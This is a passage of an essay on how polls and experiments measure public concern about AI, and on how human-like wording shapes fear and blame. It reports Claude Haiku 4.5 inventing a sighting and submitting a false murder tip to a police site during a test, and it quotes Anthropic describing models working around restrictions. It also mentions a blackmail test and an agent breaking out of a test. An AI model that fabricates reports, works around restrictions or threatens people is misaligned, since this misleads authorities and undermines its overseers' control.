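Quinnipiac's result barely changed. The Reuters/Ipsos figure was the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking the question in March, but a rise of 3 points could be chance. With a margin of error of 3 points in each poll, the margin for a change between two polls of similar size is about 4 points. Both pollsters used the same question each time, so a change in wording can't explain the results.

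YouGov's summaries sound more dramatic. *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) covers a poll from 18 to 21 September, and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* followed a week of warnings about the technology. These findings don't necessarily conflict with Quinnipiac's, because someone could become more worried about a future catastrophe without expecting AI to do more harm in their daily life. For example, a break-in at a company most people have never used gives them little reason to change their minds about the chatbot they use for recipes.

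Concern about AI was also rising before 2026. *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (Anthis, Pauketat and colleagues, 2025) reports results from the AI, Morality, and Sentience (AIMS) survey, which asked the same questions of 1,232 American adults in late 2021 and a new sample of 1,169 in spring 2023. People felt significantly more threatened by AI in 2023, and they were also more concerned about harm to AI systems themselves.

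Between those two surveys, a Google engineer claimed that the company's chatbot was sentient, OpenAI released ChatGPT, and well-known researchers and executives called for a pause in advanced AI development. Any of these could have changed people's views, and a comparison of 2021 with 2023 can't separate their effects.

Comparing polls from before and after the Hugging Face break-in does not isolate its effect on concern. By the time of the September polls, Americans had also heard about the Anthropic resignation and the companies' calls for slower development, and data centres were an issue in the congressional election campaign. Concern may also have been growing anyway. If the share of worried people rose by one point a month both before and after July, it would be two points higher in September than in July even if the break-in had no effect.

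Polls can also miss a temporary rise in concern. If concern jumped in July and faded by September, Quinnipiac's polls in March and September would not show it. Clahsen and colleagues describe a study in which the perceived risk of genetically modified food rose when the media reported more on its dangers and fell again as coverage declined. People's view of its benefits stayed lower for at least a year, so a poll that asked only about risk would have missed the lasting effect.

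Comparing people who followed the news with people who didn't would not show whether news raises concern. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 69 per cent said they had followed news about AI companies calling for slower development and more oversight. If they were more worried than the rest, the news might have worried them, or they might have followed it because they were already worried.

YouGov's split between liberals and conservatives is a stronger clue that events affect people differently. In 2023 the two groups were about equally concerned that AI could end humanity, but by 2026 liberals were 17 points more concerned. Kasperson and colleagues expect political groups to interpret the same hazard differently once it becomes part of their disputes. News content doesn't easily explain the gap, since Allaham and colleagues' examples of extinction coverage come from right-leaning outlets, while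 conservatives' concern hardly changed. Liberals may have reacted more to the same events, or become more hostile to the companies and politicians they associate with AI.

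## Why human-like descriptions might raise or lower fear

On 18 July 2026, a Philadelphia police website for unsolved murders received a false tip from an automated test at Anthropic. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the company had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 generate and carry out example tasks on randomly selected webpages. One page had a form for tips about a murder. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the tip, which described a sighting of "someone matching the description", although the website gave no description of the killer. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms. The website's records listed the tip as spam, and it never reached an investigator.

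A journalist could accurately report the incident in either of these ways:

- "Claude invented a sighting and sent the police a false tip about an unsolved murder."
- "Anthropic ran a test on live websites without ruling out form submissions, and the police received a false tip about an unsolved murder."

The actor is the model in the first sentence and the company in the second. The content also differs slightly, since only the first mentions the invented sighting and only the second mentions the gap in the instructions. Real accounts also varied in whether they made the model or the company the actor. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) put the model in the headline and described it as "posing as a person". Anthropic's own report, *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), also made the model the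 actor, listing cases of "Claude submitting a sensitive form on a real website". The police, however, said technology companies must prevent their systems from sending false information to law enforcement.

Human-like language could plausibly raise or lower fear of AI. The arguments for each effect rely on different ideas about how people respond when they see a mind in a machine.

### How people see minds in things

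*On seeing human* (Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo, 2007) proposes three reasons why people see human traits in animals, machines and other things. People know humans best, so they use that knowledge to make sense of anything that resembles one. They also want to understand and predict what happens around them, and they want company. *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind paper on the risks of human-like AI, cites a study in which people who had just been made aware of their loneliness saw vaguely humanoid robots as more human-like.

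The wish to understand is especially relevant to AI accidents, because people are more likely to see a mind in a thing that doesn't work as it should. Someone whose car won't start may call it stubborn. Readers may therefore attribute intentions to a misbehaving AI system even if a journalist avoids doing so. In that case, replacing "Claude invented" with "the model generated" would make little difference.

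People also distinguish between kinds of mind. Gray, Gray and Wegner (2007), in *Dimensions of Mind Perception*, asked 2,040 visitors to a website to compare 13 characters, including a baby, a chimpanzee, a dead woman, God and a sociable robot called Kismet. Each survey covered a single question, such as which of two characters was more able to feel pain. The researchers averaged the answers for each character and ran a factor analysis, much as psychometric researchers do with hazards. They found two dimensions:

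- Experience, which includes hunger, fear, pain, pleasure and consciousness
- Agency, which includes self-control, planning, memory, thought and morality

Agency and Experience were related to different moral judgments. When participants chose which of two characters would deserve more punishment for causing a death, their answers correlated 0.82 with Agency and 0.22 with Experience. When they chose which character it would be more painful to harm, the correlations were 0.26 with Agency and 0.85 with Experience. People tend to hold a being responsible if they think it can plan and control itself, and to want to protect it if they think it can feel.

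For AI, the most relevant part of Agency is autonomy, the capacity to govern oneself. Experience is close to sentience, the capacity to sense and feel. "Claude decided to send a tip" suggests autonomy, while "Claude panicked and sent a tip" also suggests sentience. Both descriptions are human-like, but readers might blame the model in the first case and feel a little sorry for it in the second.

Gray and colleagues didn't ask whether any of the characters frightened people, and Kismet was the only machine among them, so applying their results to fear of AI takes some guesswork. In *Rethinking people's conceptions of mental life*, Weisman, Dweck and Markman (2017) call it premature to conclude that people think of mental life as having two core parts. They suggest the two dimensions may capture only how people see the differences between beings. The dimensions would still be useful for studying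 how people see AI, since people often compare machines with other beings.

### A machine with goals seems uncontrollable

The simplest argument that human-like language raises fear has three premises:

1. Words such as "wants", "decides" and "refuses" lead readers to think that an AI system has goals of its own.
2. Readers expect a system with its own goals to resist correction.
3. People find a danger more frightening if they think nobody can control it.

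If all three are true, these words should raise concern about misalignment. There is good evidence that lack of control frightens people, since uncontrollable hazards scored high on dread in Fox-Glassman and Weber's data. Participants in Kieslich and colleagues' study also found AI that makes decisions more threatening than AI that recommends them.

Even a small effect could change priorities. In the invented comparison of a deceptive power-grid system with voice fraud, changing a single dread rating by two points changed which risk ranked first.

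Having goals does not necessarily mean resisting correction. Dogs, children and employees all have goals, and people can usually influence them by training, persuading or paying them. Someone who thinks a machine has a mind might therefore find it easier to imagine controlling it. People also dread things that have no mind, such as nuclear power.

Readers' reactions to human-like language probably depend on which goal the writer describes. "Claude was eager to finish its task" and "Claude wanted to mislead the police" both give the model a goal, but the second is much more alarming. If so, asking whether human-like language raises fear is too simple, because friendly and hostile descriptions could have opposite effects.

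### A human-like machine seems familiar

The opposite prediction starts from the idea that people are comfortable with things that resemble them:

1. Human-like language makes an AI system seem familiar.
2. People trust what seems familiar.
3. People worry less about harm from something they trust.

Akbulut and colleagues review evidence for the first two steps. In many studies, people liked and trusted robots with human-like physical features more, and had more emotional trust in voice assistants with realistic voices. Some users who felt close to their voice assistant were reluctant to swap it for an equally capable one. If this warmth becomes a general good feeling about AI, the affect heuristic implies that people will see less risk of every kind.

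However, most of this evidence is about how engineers design machines, rather than how writers describe them. A person may grow attached to a voice that answers every day, but reading the word "understands" in a news article is a much weaker experience. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, by Nanna Inie, the linguist Emily Bender and others, distinguishes design from description. Its experiment with 954 people found no overall difference in trust between human-like and plain product descriptions.

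Resemblance to humans can also repel people. Akbulut and colleagues cite research on the "uncanny valley", the strong aversion people can feel towards robots that look almost human, and a study in which people found capable androids threatening.

Familiarity may not reduce fear either. In Fox-Glassman and Weber's equation, hazards seem riskier when people think their dangers are well known. Most people know what it means to lie to the police, but few clearly understand what an "erroneous automated form submission" could lead to. The human-like description makes the Philadelphia tip easier to understand, so it might worry people more.

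### A machine in the headline hides the company

Some critics are less concerned with how frightening the machine seems than with who disappears from the story. Their argument is roughly this:

1. A sentence with an AI system as the actor often leaves out the people who built, tested and released it.
2. Readers blame the actor they read about.
3. The more they blame the machine, the less they blame the company.
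4. People who don't blame the company pay less attention to the commercial decisions and pressures behind the harm.

If this is right, human-like language makes structural and corporate risks less noticeable. Gray and colleagues' results partly support the second step, because people thought characters with more Agency deserved more punishment. Writers also leave out companies. Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) reviewed 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found that almost none discussed the economic, material or institutional conditions that AI development depends on, such as investment, chips and data centres. Most treated AI as an autonomous agent whose abilities keep growing. But the review didn't test how readers respond to such papers.

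The third step is doubtful because blaming one party doesn't have to reduce the blame on another. People can call a dog that bites a child dangerous and still blame its owner. Gray and colleagues asked people which of two characters deserved more punishment, not how they would divide blame between a machine and its maker. The Philadelphia police knew that a model had written the tip, but they addressed their statement to technology companies and called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable". However, the police have to find somebody they can hold responsible, and ordinary readers may be more willing to blame only the machine.

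Making the company the subject of the sentence would not necessarily draw attention to structural risk either. Readers of "Anthropic ran a test without ruling out form submissions" might blame a careless company instead of a misbehaving machine. They might conclude that this company should write better instructions, without considering the competition that pushes every developer to test and release systems quickly. A writer would have to describe that competition to make people worry about it.

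The argument also applies to misuse. A headline such as "AI clones voices to rob pensioners" leaves out the fraudsters, so readers might see the crime as a fault in the technology.

### Machine minds sound like science fiction

Human-like language could also make people take misalignment less seriously:

1. Talk of machines that think, scheme or want things reminds people of films.
2. People treat dangers they know from films as unlikely.
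3. People give low priority to dangers they consider unlikely.

There is some indirect support for this. Brauner and colleagues' German participants doubted that AI would destroy humanity, and superintelligence ranked low in Clearer Thinking's survey. Neither result shows that films were the reason, since people could doubt these scenarios without having seen robots on screen.

Films may also have the opposite effect by giving people a clear picture of a danger they would otherwise struggle to imagine. The truck driver who mentioned *Terminator* to Ortutay and Sanders was explaining his worries about AI. Bareis and colleagues note that takeover scenarios sound like science-fiction blockbusters, but they think the drama helps these scenarios win attention from journalists and politicians. They complain that policymakers take the scenarios too seriously, and they borrow the phrase "wishful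 worries" for problems that would be nice to have compared with present suffering.

Human-like descriptions of AI are unlikely to make people both dismiss AI catastrophe and pay too much attention to it, unless different people react differently. The same speech might appeal to a politician looking for a dramatic cause and put off a sceptical voter. Reactions may also have changed over time. Before 2026, an AI agent escaping from a test and breaking into another company's computers was mostly a film plot, but readers have now seen it in the news.

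### Should writers avoid human-like language?

The main argument against human-like language is that it misleads people, whether or not it frightens them. Inie, Bender and their colleagues warn that people may rely on a system too heavily in medicine or finance, assume that a system that does one thing well, such as finding patterns in data, is equally good at ethical judgment, and find it harder to say who is responsible when a system fails. The researchers prefer the term "probabilistic automation". They also cite Emily Tucker, who runs a privacy research centre at Georgetown Law and said in 2022 that she intended to stop using the terms "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning".

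Bareis and colleagues make a related criticism of research on existential risk. They found that many papers define AI by comparing it with humans, and that a considerable share link loss of control to consciousness, sentience or autonomy. Authors tended to assume that machines would acquire these capacities, without explaining how. The reviewers think even the name of a well-known test, "Humanity's Last Exam", suggests that humanity is in danger if AI passes.

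Their sample probably exaggerates how common such language is. They searched two academic databases in September 2024 for terms such as "human extinction", "uncontrollable AI" and "rogue AI", a search bound to return papers with dramatic language. They also left out work outside those databases, such as blogs and books, where much of the debate about AI takeover happens.

Others, particularly people who worry about AI takeover, defend comparisons with humans. They argue that humans are the most familiar example of beings that pursue goals flexibly, hide their intentions and find ways around obstacles, so the comparison helps people see why a capable agent could be dangerous. Chatbots also learn from human writing and resemble people in many ways, so comparing them with people may be less misleading than comparing them with a calculator. These defenders accept that the comparison can lead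 readers to assume that a machine with human abilities also has human kindness.

The Philadelphia case supports arguments both for and against human-like descriptions. According to Fortune, Anthropic calls most of the behaviour in its report "persistence", meaning that the model works around a restriction instead of stopping. Though the word describes a human trait, it also helps readers understand that blocking one route may not be enough. "Software error" would suggest a one-off bug. But nothing in the incident justifies saying that Claude felt guilty or wanted attention.

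Defenders of human-like language make their strongest case for words about autonomy that describe what a system does, such as planning or working around a restriction. Critics are more convincing about sentience, since a writer can explain why an agent is dangerous without claiming that it feels anything. They are also right that stories often leave out the companies, but writers can name the company and still use human-like verbs. For example, they could write that Claude invented a sighting during a test in which Anthropic had not ruled out submitting forms.

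### What each argument predicts

The four arguments could all be partly right. *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation* sorts human-like wording into four kinds: words for thinking ("believe"), words for independent action ("choose"), biological metaphors ("neurons") and words for communication ("tell"). "Choose" might raise fear by making a system seem harder to control, while "tell" might lower it by making the system seem friendlier. If a text contained both, these effects could cancel out, and a researcher who measured only average worry might wrongly conclude that wording has no effect.

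The arguments also differ in whether they predict a change in how much people worry or in which risks they prioritize. If human-like language makes all AI seem trustworthy, people may worry less about every risk but rank the risks in the same order. If it makes misalignment sound like fiction, misuse and structural risk would move up the ranking without anyone worrying more about them. The table shows how each argument predicts concern about each kind of risk will change.

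| Effect of human-like language | Misalignment | Misuse | Structural risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Makes the machine seem uncontrollable | Rises | Little change | Little change |
| Makes the machine seem familiar and trustworthy | Falls | Falls | Falls |
| Hides the company | May rise, if readers blame the machine | Falls, if it also hides the criminal | Falls |
| Sounds like science fiction | Falls | Little change | Little change |

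## Experiments that change only the wording

Researchers can test these predictions by giving similar groups of people the same information in different words. Hou and colleagues did this with 815 Americans between January and May 2026, in one of the few such experiments on public views of AI.

### The same articles in two versions

The researchers chose three published articles about large language models, the technology behind chatbots, and three about recommendation systems. The language-model articles were an explainer from the internet company Cloudflare, a feature from *MIT Technology Review* and OpenAI's announcement of its o1-preview model. They cut each set to seven or eight pages and edited it into human-like and plain versions. For example, one human-like passage states that nobody fully understands how the models "think and make the decisions they do", while the plain version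 refers to "the mechanisms behind them".

Participants came from Prolific, a website where people take surveys for money, and the researchers excluded anyone who had a computer science degree or had taken a course in AI. They randomly gave each of the four texts to 200 people, and gave another 100 people articles warning about the dangers of AI. Everyone answered questions about AI before and after reading their articles. A short test followed each article, and the researchers dropped people who got fewer than seven of the nine answers right.

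The questions produced thirteen outcomes:

- how responsible the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI itself are for harm (three outcomes)
- whether humans could lose control of AI (one)
- whether AI will match or replace doctors, teachers, experts and human company, and whether people would want it to treat patients or teach children (six, plus an average of the six)
- how well testing can make AI safe (one)
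- whether AI is good or bad for society (one)

Loss of control is close to misalignment, and the replacement of workers is a structural risk. No outcome measured worry about misuse.

Asking people both before and after they read was important because the two groups differed from the start. On the question about society, where higher scores are more positive, people averaged 2.20 before reading the human-like text on language models and 1.84 before reading the plain text. Afterwards the averages were 2.33 and 1.97, so both groups had risen by 0.13. A researcher who saw only the final answers would have concluded that human-like wording made people much more positive about AI. The initial gap may be due to chance or to the reading test, which removed 38 of the 200 people given the plain text and 25 of the 200 given the human-like one.

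### How strong is the evidence for no effect?

A conventional significance test can fail to find an effect, but it can't show that there isn't one. Hou and colleagues therefore used **Bayes factors**, which compare how well two hypotheses predict the results. The first hypothesis was that wording makes no difference. The second was that it makes some difference in either direction, typically of up to half a point on a five-point scale. A Bayes factor of 5 in favour of no effect means that the results were five times as likely under the first hypothesis as under the second.

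The researchers treat a Bayes factor below 3 as inconclusive, one from 3 to 10 as moderate evidence and one above 10 as strong evidence. The table shows Bayes factors in favour of no effect for eight of the thirteen outcomes. A Bayes factor below 1 would favour an effect.

| Outcome | Both technologies | Language models | Recommendation systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of control | 7.14 | 1.94 | 4.88 |
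| Replacement of people (average) | 9.17 | 3.28 | 8.76 |
| AI will match human teachers | 1.78 | 0.63 | 3.76 |
| User's responsibility | 6.67 | 2.64 | 1.55 |
| Developer's responsibility | 6.36 | 4.91 | 3.63 |
| AI's responsibility | 7.32 | 2.82 | 4.33 |
| Safety testing | 7.96 | 3.08 | 6.09 |
| Impact on society | 8.21 | 6.64 | 5.32 |

With both technologies combined, the evidence favoured no effect on twelve of the thirteen outcomes and was inconclusive on the other, whether AI will match human teachers. For language models alone, it favoured no effect on seven outcomes and was inconclusive on the rest, including loss of control.

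The probability that a hypothesis is true depends on both the Bayes factor and what someone believed beforehand. A person who thought the two hypotheses equally likely should be about 88 per cent confident of no effect after seeing the combined result for loss of control (7.14 ÷ 8.14), but only 66 per cent confident after seeing the result for language models alone (1.94 ÷ 2.94).

The language-model result is more relevant to misalignment, since few people fear that a film recommendation system will escape human control. Agreement with the statements about losing control fell by 0.29 points among people who read the human-like text about language models and by 0.41 among those who read the plain one. The "uncontrollable machine" argument predicts a gap in this direction. Judging by the paper's significance test, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from slightly below zero to about a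 quarter of a point, compared with the observed 0.12. For recommendation systems, the gap was 0.06 in the opposite direction. Averaging the two gives a gap of only 0.03, which partly explains why the combined result looks so firm.

Agreement fell in every group because the statements changed. Before reading, people judged fairly mild claims, such as that AI can influence people's opinions, and afterwards they judged stronger ones, such as that humans may become unable to turn off advanced AI. The fall therefore doesn't mean that the articles reassured anyone. The groups can still be compared fairly because everyone saw the same statements.

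### Articles that warn of danger

The fifth group read excerpts from a Center for AI Safety paper on catastrophic AI risks, a *New York Times* article about warnings from the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and Anthropic's report on the blackmail test. Hou and colleagues included these to check whether a single reading session could change anyone's mind, and found that it could. The table shows how each group's average answers changed on three of the five-point scales.

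| Articles | Loss of control | Confidence in safety testing | AI is good for society |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models, human-like | −0.29 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Language models, plain | −0.41 | +0.27 | +0.13 |
| Recommendation systems, human-like | −0.75 | +0.16 | +0.10 |
| Recommendation systems, plain | −0.69 | +0.13 | +0.05 |
| Danger warnings | −0.14 | −0.32 | −0.40 |

The Bayes factor was over 147,000 for a change in views of AI's impact on society and 37 for a change in confidence in safety testing. The researchers found the evidence on loss of control inconclusive, but the warnings probably did raise concern about it. The researchers compared readers of the warnings only with their own earlier answers, and the later statements were harder to agree with. These readers agreed with the later statements more than any other group did, by about 0.2 points over readers of the language-model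 articles and 0.6 over readers of the recommendation articles.

The warnings didn't change people's average expectations about AI replacing workers (Bayes factor of 7 in favour of no change). They also had little effect on how people ranked the responsibility of users and developers. Warnings can therefore change priorities by raising some concerns and not others. These results don't show whether warnings of catastrophe also reduce other concerns.

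An article's subject mattered far more than its wording. The warnings moved views of AI's impact on society by 0.4 points, while human-like wording in the language-model articles made no difference to those views. But the comparison doesn't fully separate facts from style, because Hou and colleagues left the language of the warnings unedited, and an account of a model threatening an executive is hard to write without human-like verbs. A plain version of the warnings would have shown whether the verbs contributed.

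The researchers also asked people to describe a picture of a conversation with a chatbot before and after reading, to see whether they would start using human-like language. An AI model counted the human-like phrases, and its counts agreed well with the researchers' own on a sample of 100 descriptions. The paper reports "strong evidence" that people used more such phrases after reading the warnings, but gives a Bayes factor of 2.671. That is inconclusive by the paper's own thresholds, so either the description or the number is wrong. There is much stronger evidence, with a Bayes factor of 18, that human-like articles about language models influenced people's descriptions no more than plain ones did.

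### Wording and trust

The argument that human-like language makes AI seem safer depends on trust, which two other projects measured. For *From "AI" to Probabilistic Automation*, Inie, Bender and their colleagues invented eight pairs of products, such as two legal assistants or two systems for diagnosing illness online. They wrote a human-like and a plain description of each product, both under 80 words. Participants, mostly from South Africa and the UK, read the human-like description of one product in each pair and the plain description of the other, then said which product they would trust more.

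The researchers randomly chose which product got the human-like description. If wording made no difference, people would choose the product with that description about half the time, even if one product in a pair was much more appealing. They did so in 2,544 of 4,985 choices, or 51 per cent, which is well within what chance would produce. The result was almost the same when the researchers asked which product would work better for its users in general.

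Some products did better with human-like descriptions, though. People preferred the human-like versions of personal assistants in two separate rounds, each using a different kind of human-like wording. But they tended to prefer Judy, a legal system, when its description mentioned a "CPU" rather than a "brain". With so many products and groups to compare, a few differences will look significant by chance, but the result for personal assistants is harder to dismiss because it appeared twice.

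The participants' comments show that plain wording can keep people from recognising AI. One plain description used "weighted networks" in place of "neural networks", and a participant chose that product because "this one doesn't use neural networks". Another trusted a plainly described email assistant more than "any AI", without realising that the assistant was AI. If people are wary of AI, a plain description may make them less wary only because they don't recognise what they are reading about.

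*Effects of Framing and Identity Cues in Science Communication* (Silva Luna, Bilandzic and Bürger, 2026) varied both wording and emphasis. In the first of its two German experiments, 862 people read a news article about a study in which an AI chatbot answered patients' questions better than doctors did. One version stressed progress, and the other stressed harm and uncertainty. Each came in three forms, which described the chatbot as warm and empathetic, as precise and objective, or as neither.

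The table shows average trust in AI on a seven-point scale, compared with trust among readers of the risk article that had neither description. The figures are estimates from the researchers' statistical model for a person with average knowledge and experience of AI.

| Article | Neither description | Human-like | Machine-like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stresses risk | 0 | +0.28 | +0.48 |
| Stresses progress | +0.43 | +0.31 | +0.43 |

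Trust was lowest among people who read about the risks with no description of the chatbot's character. Machine-like wording raised trust among readers of the risk article but not among readers of the progress article. The gain from human-like wording was smaller and could be due to chance after the researchers corrected for the number of tests. They had expected descriptions to raise trust most among readers of the progress article, and they suggest that readers of the risk article may have been looking for reassurance.

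These results don't support the idea that human-like language is especially reassuring, since "precise" did at least as well as "warm". They also don't test wording alone, because a journalist who calls a chatbot precise rather than empathetic is making a claim about its accuracy, and readers could reasonably trust a precise medical chatbot more.

In the second experiment, 868 people read an article about AI and labour shortages, again stressing either progress or risk, and then chatted with a bot about brain–computer interfaces. Some talked to "Kai", which had a human face and a warm style, and others to "InfoBot", which had a picture of a chip and kept to the facts. People felt more of a personal connection with Kai, by about half a point, but didn't trust it more overall. The progress article reduced fear compared with the risk article, but this accounted for only about 0.05 points of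 extra trust.

Both German samples probably included many inattentive people. Silva Luna and colleagues had planned to exclude anyone who gave the same answer throughout more than one block of questions. That rule would have removed about three-quarters of the participants, so they relaxed it to five blocks before analysing the data. Some of the uniform answers may have been sincere, but careless ones would make small effects of wording harder to detect.

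### Who gets the blame

Grammar can change how people assign blame for ordinary accidents. In an earlier experiment, people read about a woman who set a tablecloth on fire while reaching for a napkin. They blamed her more, and thought she owed more money, when the text said that she toppled the candle than when it said that the candle toppled. Petersen and Almor (2025), in *Agentive linguistic framing affects responsibility assignments toward AIs and their creators*, tested whether making an AI system the actor in a sentence has a similar effect.

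The 122 participants, students at the University of South Carolina, read a story about "Dr. A.I.", a medical chatbot made by the company Health A.I. In one version, Dr. A.I. "made an error when it recommended a dangerous home cure". In the other, the dangerous recommendation "was generated by Dr A.I.". In both versions, several people went to hospital and one died. The students then rated from 1 to 100 how responsible the AI, the company and the patients were.

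On average, the wording barely changed how much students blamed the AI, which scored 49.9 when described as the actor and 49.1 when described as a tool. Petersen and Almor found an effect only when they accounted for the students' experience with AI. Students with little experience blamed the AI more when it was described as the actor, but those with more experience did not. This fits the idea that people fall back on human comparisons when they don't know how a system works. The idea also fits an earlier pair of studies, in which factory workers saw a robot as more human-like after reading that "Paul" waits patiently during the lunch break, but technology students did not.

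Petersen and Almor also report that everyone blamed the company less when the AI was the actor, as critics of human-like language fear. This claim is doubtful. The company's average rating was slightly higher when the AI was the actor (72.1) than when it was a tool (69.3). In the statistical models, the effects have the same signs for the company as for the AI. If both models use the same setup, students with little experience should have blamed the company more, not less, when the AI was the actor.

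In his dissertation, *Anthropomorphism in Language and Thought*, Petersen (2025) reports that making AI the actor can also raise its perceived responsibility for good outcomes, which matters for how people assign credit. In 2018 the auction house Christie's sold a portrait made with AI for $432,500 and told the public that it was "not the product of a human mind". The money went to Obvious, the Parisian art collective that had selected and printed the image, and none went to Robbie Barrat, a young programmer whose code the collective had apparently reused.

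*Who Gets Credit for AI-Generated Art?* (Epstein, Levine and colleagues, 2020) reports an experiment based on this sale. The researchers described a similar AI system to some people as a tool that an artist used and to others as an artist in its own right. Participants in the second group saw the AI as more human-like and gave it more responsibility. They gave less responsibility to the human artist but more to the technologist who had created the learning algorithm. When they divided money among the people involved, they also gave the artist less and the technologist more.

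In Epstein and colleagues' experiment, human-like language shifted responsibility from the person who used the AI to the person who built it, which does not fit well with the argument that such language hides the company. Perhaps people thought that whoever creates an independent machine must answer for what it does, as a parent might for a child. Epstein and colleagues acknowledge that they changed the AI's apparent behaviour as well as the wording, so they can't say which caused the shift.

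| Effect of making the AI seem like the actor | Blame or credit for the AI | For the maker | For the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epstein and colleagues | Higher | Higher | Lower |
| Petersen and Almor | Higher among people with little AI experience | Reported lower, but average slightly higher | No clear effect |
| Hou and colleagues | Little or no effect overall | Little or no effect | Little or no effect overall |

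Hou and colleagues asked people to rank the user, the developer or deployer, and the AI by how responsible each was for several harms. On average, people ranked the user first, the developer or deployer second and the AI last, and human-like wording did not change that order. The results may differ from those of Petersen and Almor and Epstein and colleagues because those studies reworded the event that people judged. Hou and colleagues instead changed the wording of background articles and then gave everyone identical accidents to judge, such as a restaurant's chatbot giving a customer the wrong opening hours. Reading that models "think" may have little influence on whom people blame for a mistake like that. A news report about a particular failure is closer to the story of Dr. A.I., so its wording might matter more.

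The form of the question also affects the results. In a ranking without ties, the AI can move up only if another party moves down. Petersen and Almor's students instead rated each party separately. Their average ratings for the company, the AI and the patients totaled about 162 out of a possible 300, which would have been impossible if they had been dividing a fixed 100 points of blame.

Brookings' *Anthropomorphic AI terms create gaps in accountability* (2026) warns that human-like terms in policy can shift perceived agency away from developers, deployers and institutions. The experiments give only weak and inconsistent support for this claim about developers. They don't test it for institutions, because participants had no way to blame a regulator, a competitor or the pressure to release products quickly. A participant who thought Health A.I. had rushed its chatbot to market because its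 rivals were doing the same could express that only by giving the company a high score.

The link between human-like wording and structural risk is largely untested. Researchers could test it by asking whether people support industry-wide rules after reading versions of an accident report that differ only in wording.

### Small edits and single readings

Hou and colleagues did not ask whether people who read the human-like articles saw AI as more human-like. The closest measure was the writing task, which suggests that, for language models, the edits did not change how people described a chatbot. The wording may not have changed how anyone saw AI, in which case the experiment can't show whether seeing a mind in a machine makes people more afraid of it. Experiments that describe machines with different kinds of mind are better suited to that question.

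Nearly nine in ten participants had used a chatbot, so the wording of an article was only one influence on their ideas about AI. The same edits might have had more effect a few years earlier, or on people who had never used a chatbot. The participants, recruited through Prolific, also differed from the general US population. Their median age was 37, only 7 per cent said they were over 60, and 43 per cent were Democrats or leaned Democratic, compared with 26 per cent who were Republicans or leaned Republican.

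Reading three articles in one sitting is very different from reading years of headlines about what AI wants, thinks and decides. Small effects might add up over time or fade between readings. Hou and colleagues suggest studying repeated exposure, which would require giving people different versions of the news for weeks or months.

Inie and Bender found no overall effect on trust, but they still argue for plainer language. In *We need to talk about how we talk about AI*, published in Tech Policy Press, they call for greater accuracy in science, journalism and everyday speech, and warn that misleading descriptions may harm vulnerable people most. The null result doesn't refute either point, because a description can be inaccurate without making readers more trusting, and a small group can be harmed even if average trust doesn't change.

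None of these experiments asked people to choose between AI risks, which is their largest gap as evidence about public priorities. Hou and colleagues measured concern about losing control and expectations of job losses on different scales, so their results can't show which of the two people would put first. The size of the effects gives some indirect evidence. In Quinnipiac's September poll, misuse led autonomous agents by 19 points, so nearly one respondent in ten would have had to switch from misuse to agents to produce a tie. Changing the verbs moved concern about language models by 0.12 points, an effect that is modest at most and may not be real, so a single reading is unlikely to change that many answers. Wording could matter more where two risks are almost level, as human control and protecting workers were in the AP-NORC poll.

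## Experiments that change the kind of mind described

Hou and colleagues' edits to their articles may not have changed how anyone saw AI. Other researchers have described machines that differ in what they can do or feel, which should change readers' views much more. These experiments test whether people fear AI more once they believe it has a certain kind of mind. They can't isolate the effect of wording, because a machine that can choose its own goals is different from one that can't.

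### Robots that can disobey

This research began with robots. In *Can we control it?* (2017), Złotowski, Yogeeswaran and Bartneck showed Americans a video of robots performing various tasks. They told some viewers that the robots were autonomous and could disregard human commands, and told others that the robots could only obey. The first group considered robots in general more threatening, both to jobs, resources and safety and to human identity, and was more opposed to robotics research. The sample was 176 people, according to *Security Considerations in AI-Robotics*, a 2023 research survey.

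This result fits the argument that people fear a machine with its own goals because they expect it to resist correction. But the video told viewers that the robots could ignore orders, so the result doesn't show that people would expect a machine to disobey just because it makes its own choices.

In an earlier experiment, a human appearance alone did not make robots threatening. Yogeeswaran, Złotowski and colleagues (2016), in *The Interactive Effects of Robot Anthropomorphism and Robot Ability on Perceived Threat*, showed 311 Americans a short documentary that included an interview with a robot. Some saw an android with hair, skin and clothes, built to look like its engineer. Others saw NAO, a small humanoid robot that nobody would mistake for a person. Some viewers heard that the new robots could outperform humans at tasks such as tennis and chess, while others heard only that the robots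 could do these tasks.

| Threat to jobs, safety and resources, 1 to 7 | Android | NAO |
|---|---|---|
| Robots outperform humans | 4.88 | 4.25 |
| No comparison with humans | 4.33 | 4.49 |

The android raised perceived threat, and perceived threat to human identity, only among people who heard that robots outperform humans. Support for robotics research followed a similar pattern, though that evidence was weaker. Yogeeswaran and colleagues suggest that a superior machine-like robot may seem to be under human control, whereas a superior android reminds people of films in which androids fight humans.

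*I, Robot* reports, from three small studies of mostly female students, that pictures of human-like robots made people see more potential damage to humans and their identity, because the robots blurred the line between people and machines. In the second study, students who thought a mechanical-looking robot could plan or feel also tended to see it as more damaging, but this link was weak or absent for androids.

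Hearing that machines have minds can unsettle people's sense of what makes humans special without making them expect more harm. *Anti Robot Speciesism* (2025) describes an experiment in which people watched a video arguing either that robots could have minds or that they could not. People who heard that robots could have minds saw them as a greater threat to human distinctiveness (5.06 against 4.08), but not to safety (4.21 against 4.33) or jobs (6.09 against 6.35). They were nevertheless more comfortable with the robots.

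### An assistant called Corion

In such a video, "mind" covers both autonomy and sentience, which stories about AI usually combine. Pauketat, Shank and colleagues (2026) separated them in four experiments with 2,702 American adults, reported in *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI*. Participants read about Corion, an invented "smart artificial assistant" that does calculations, solves problems and looks up information.

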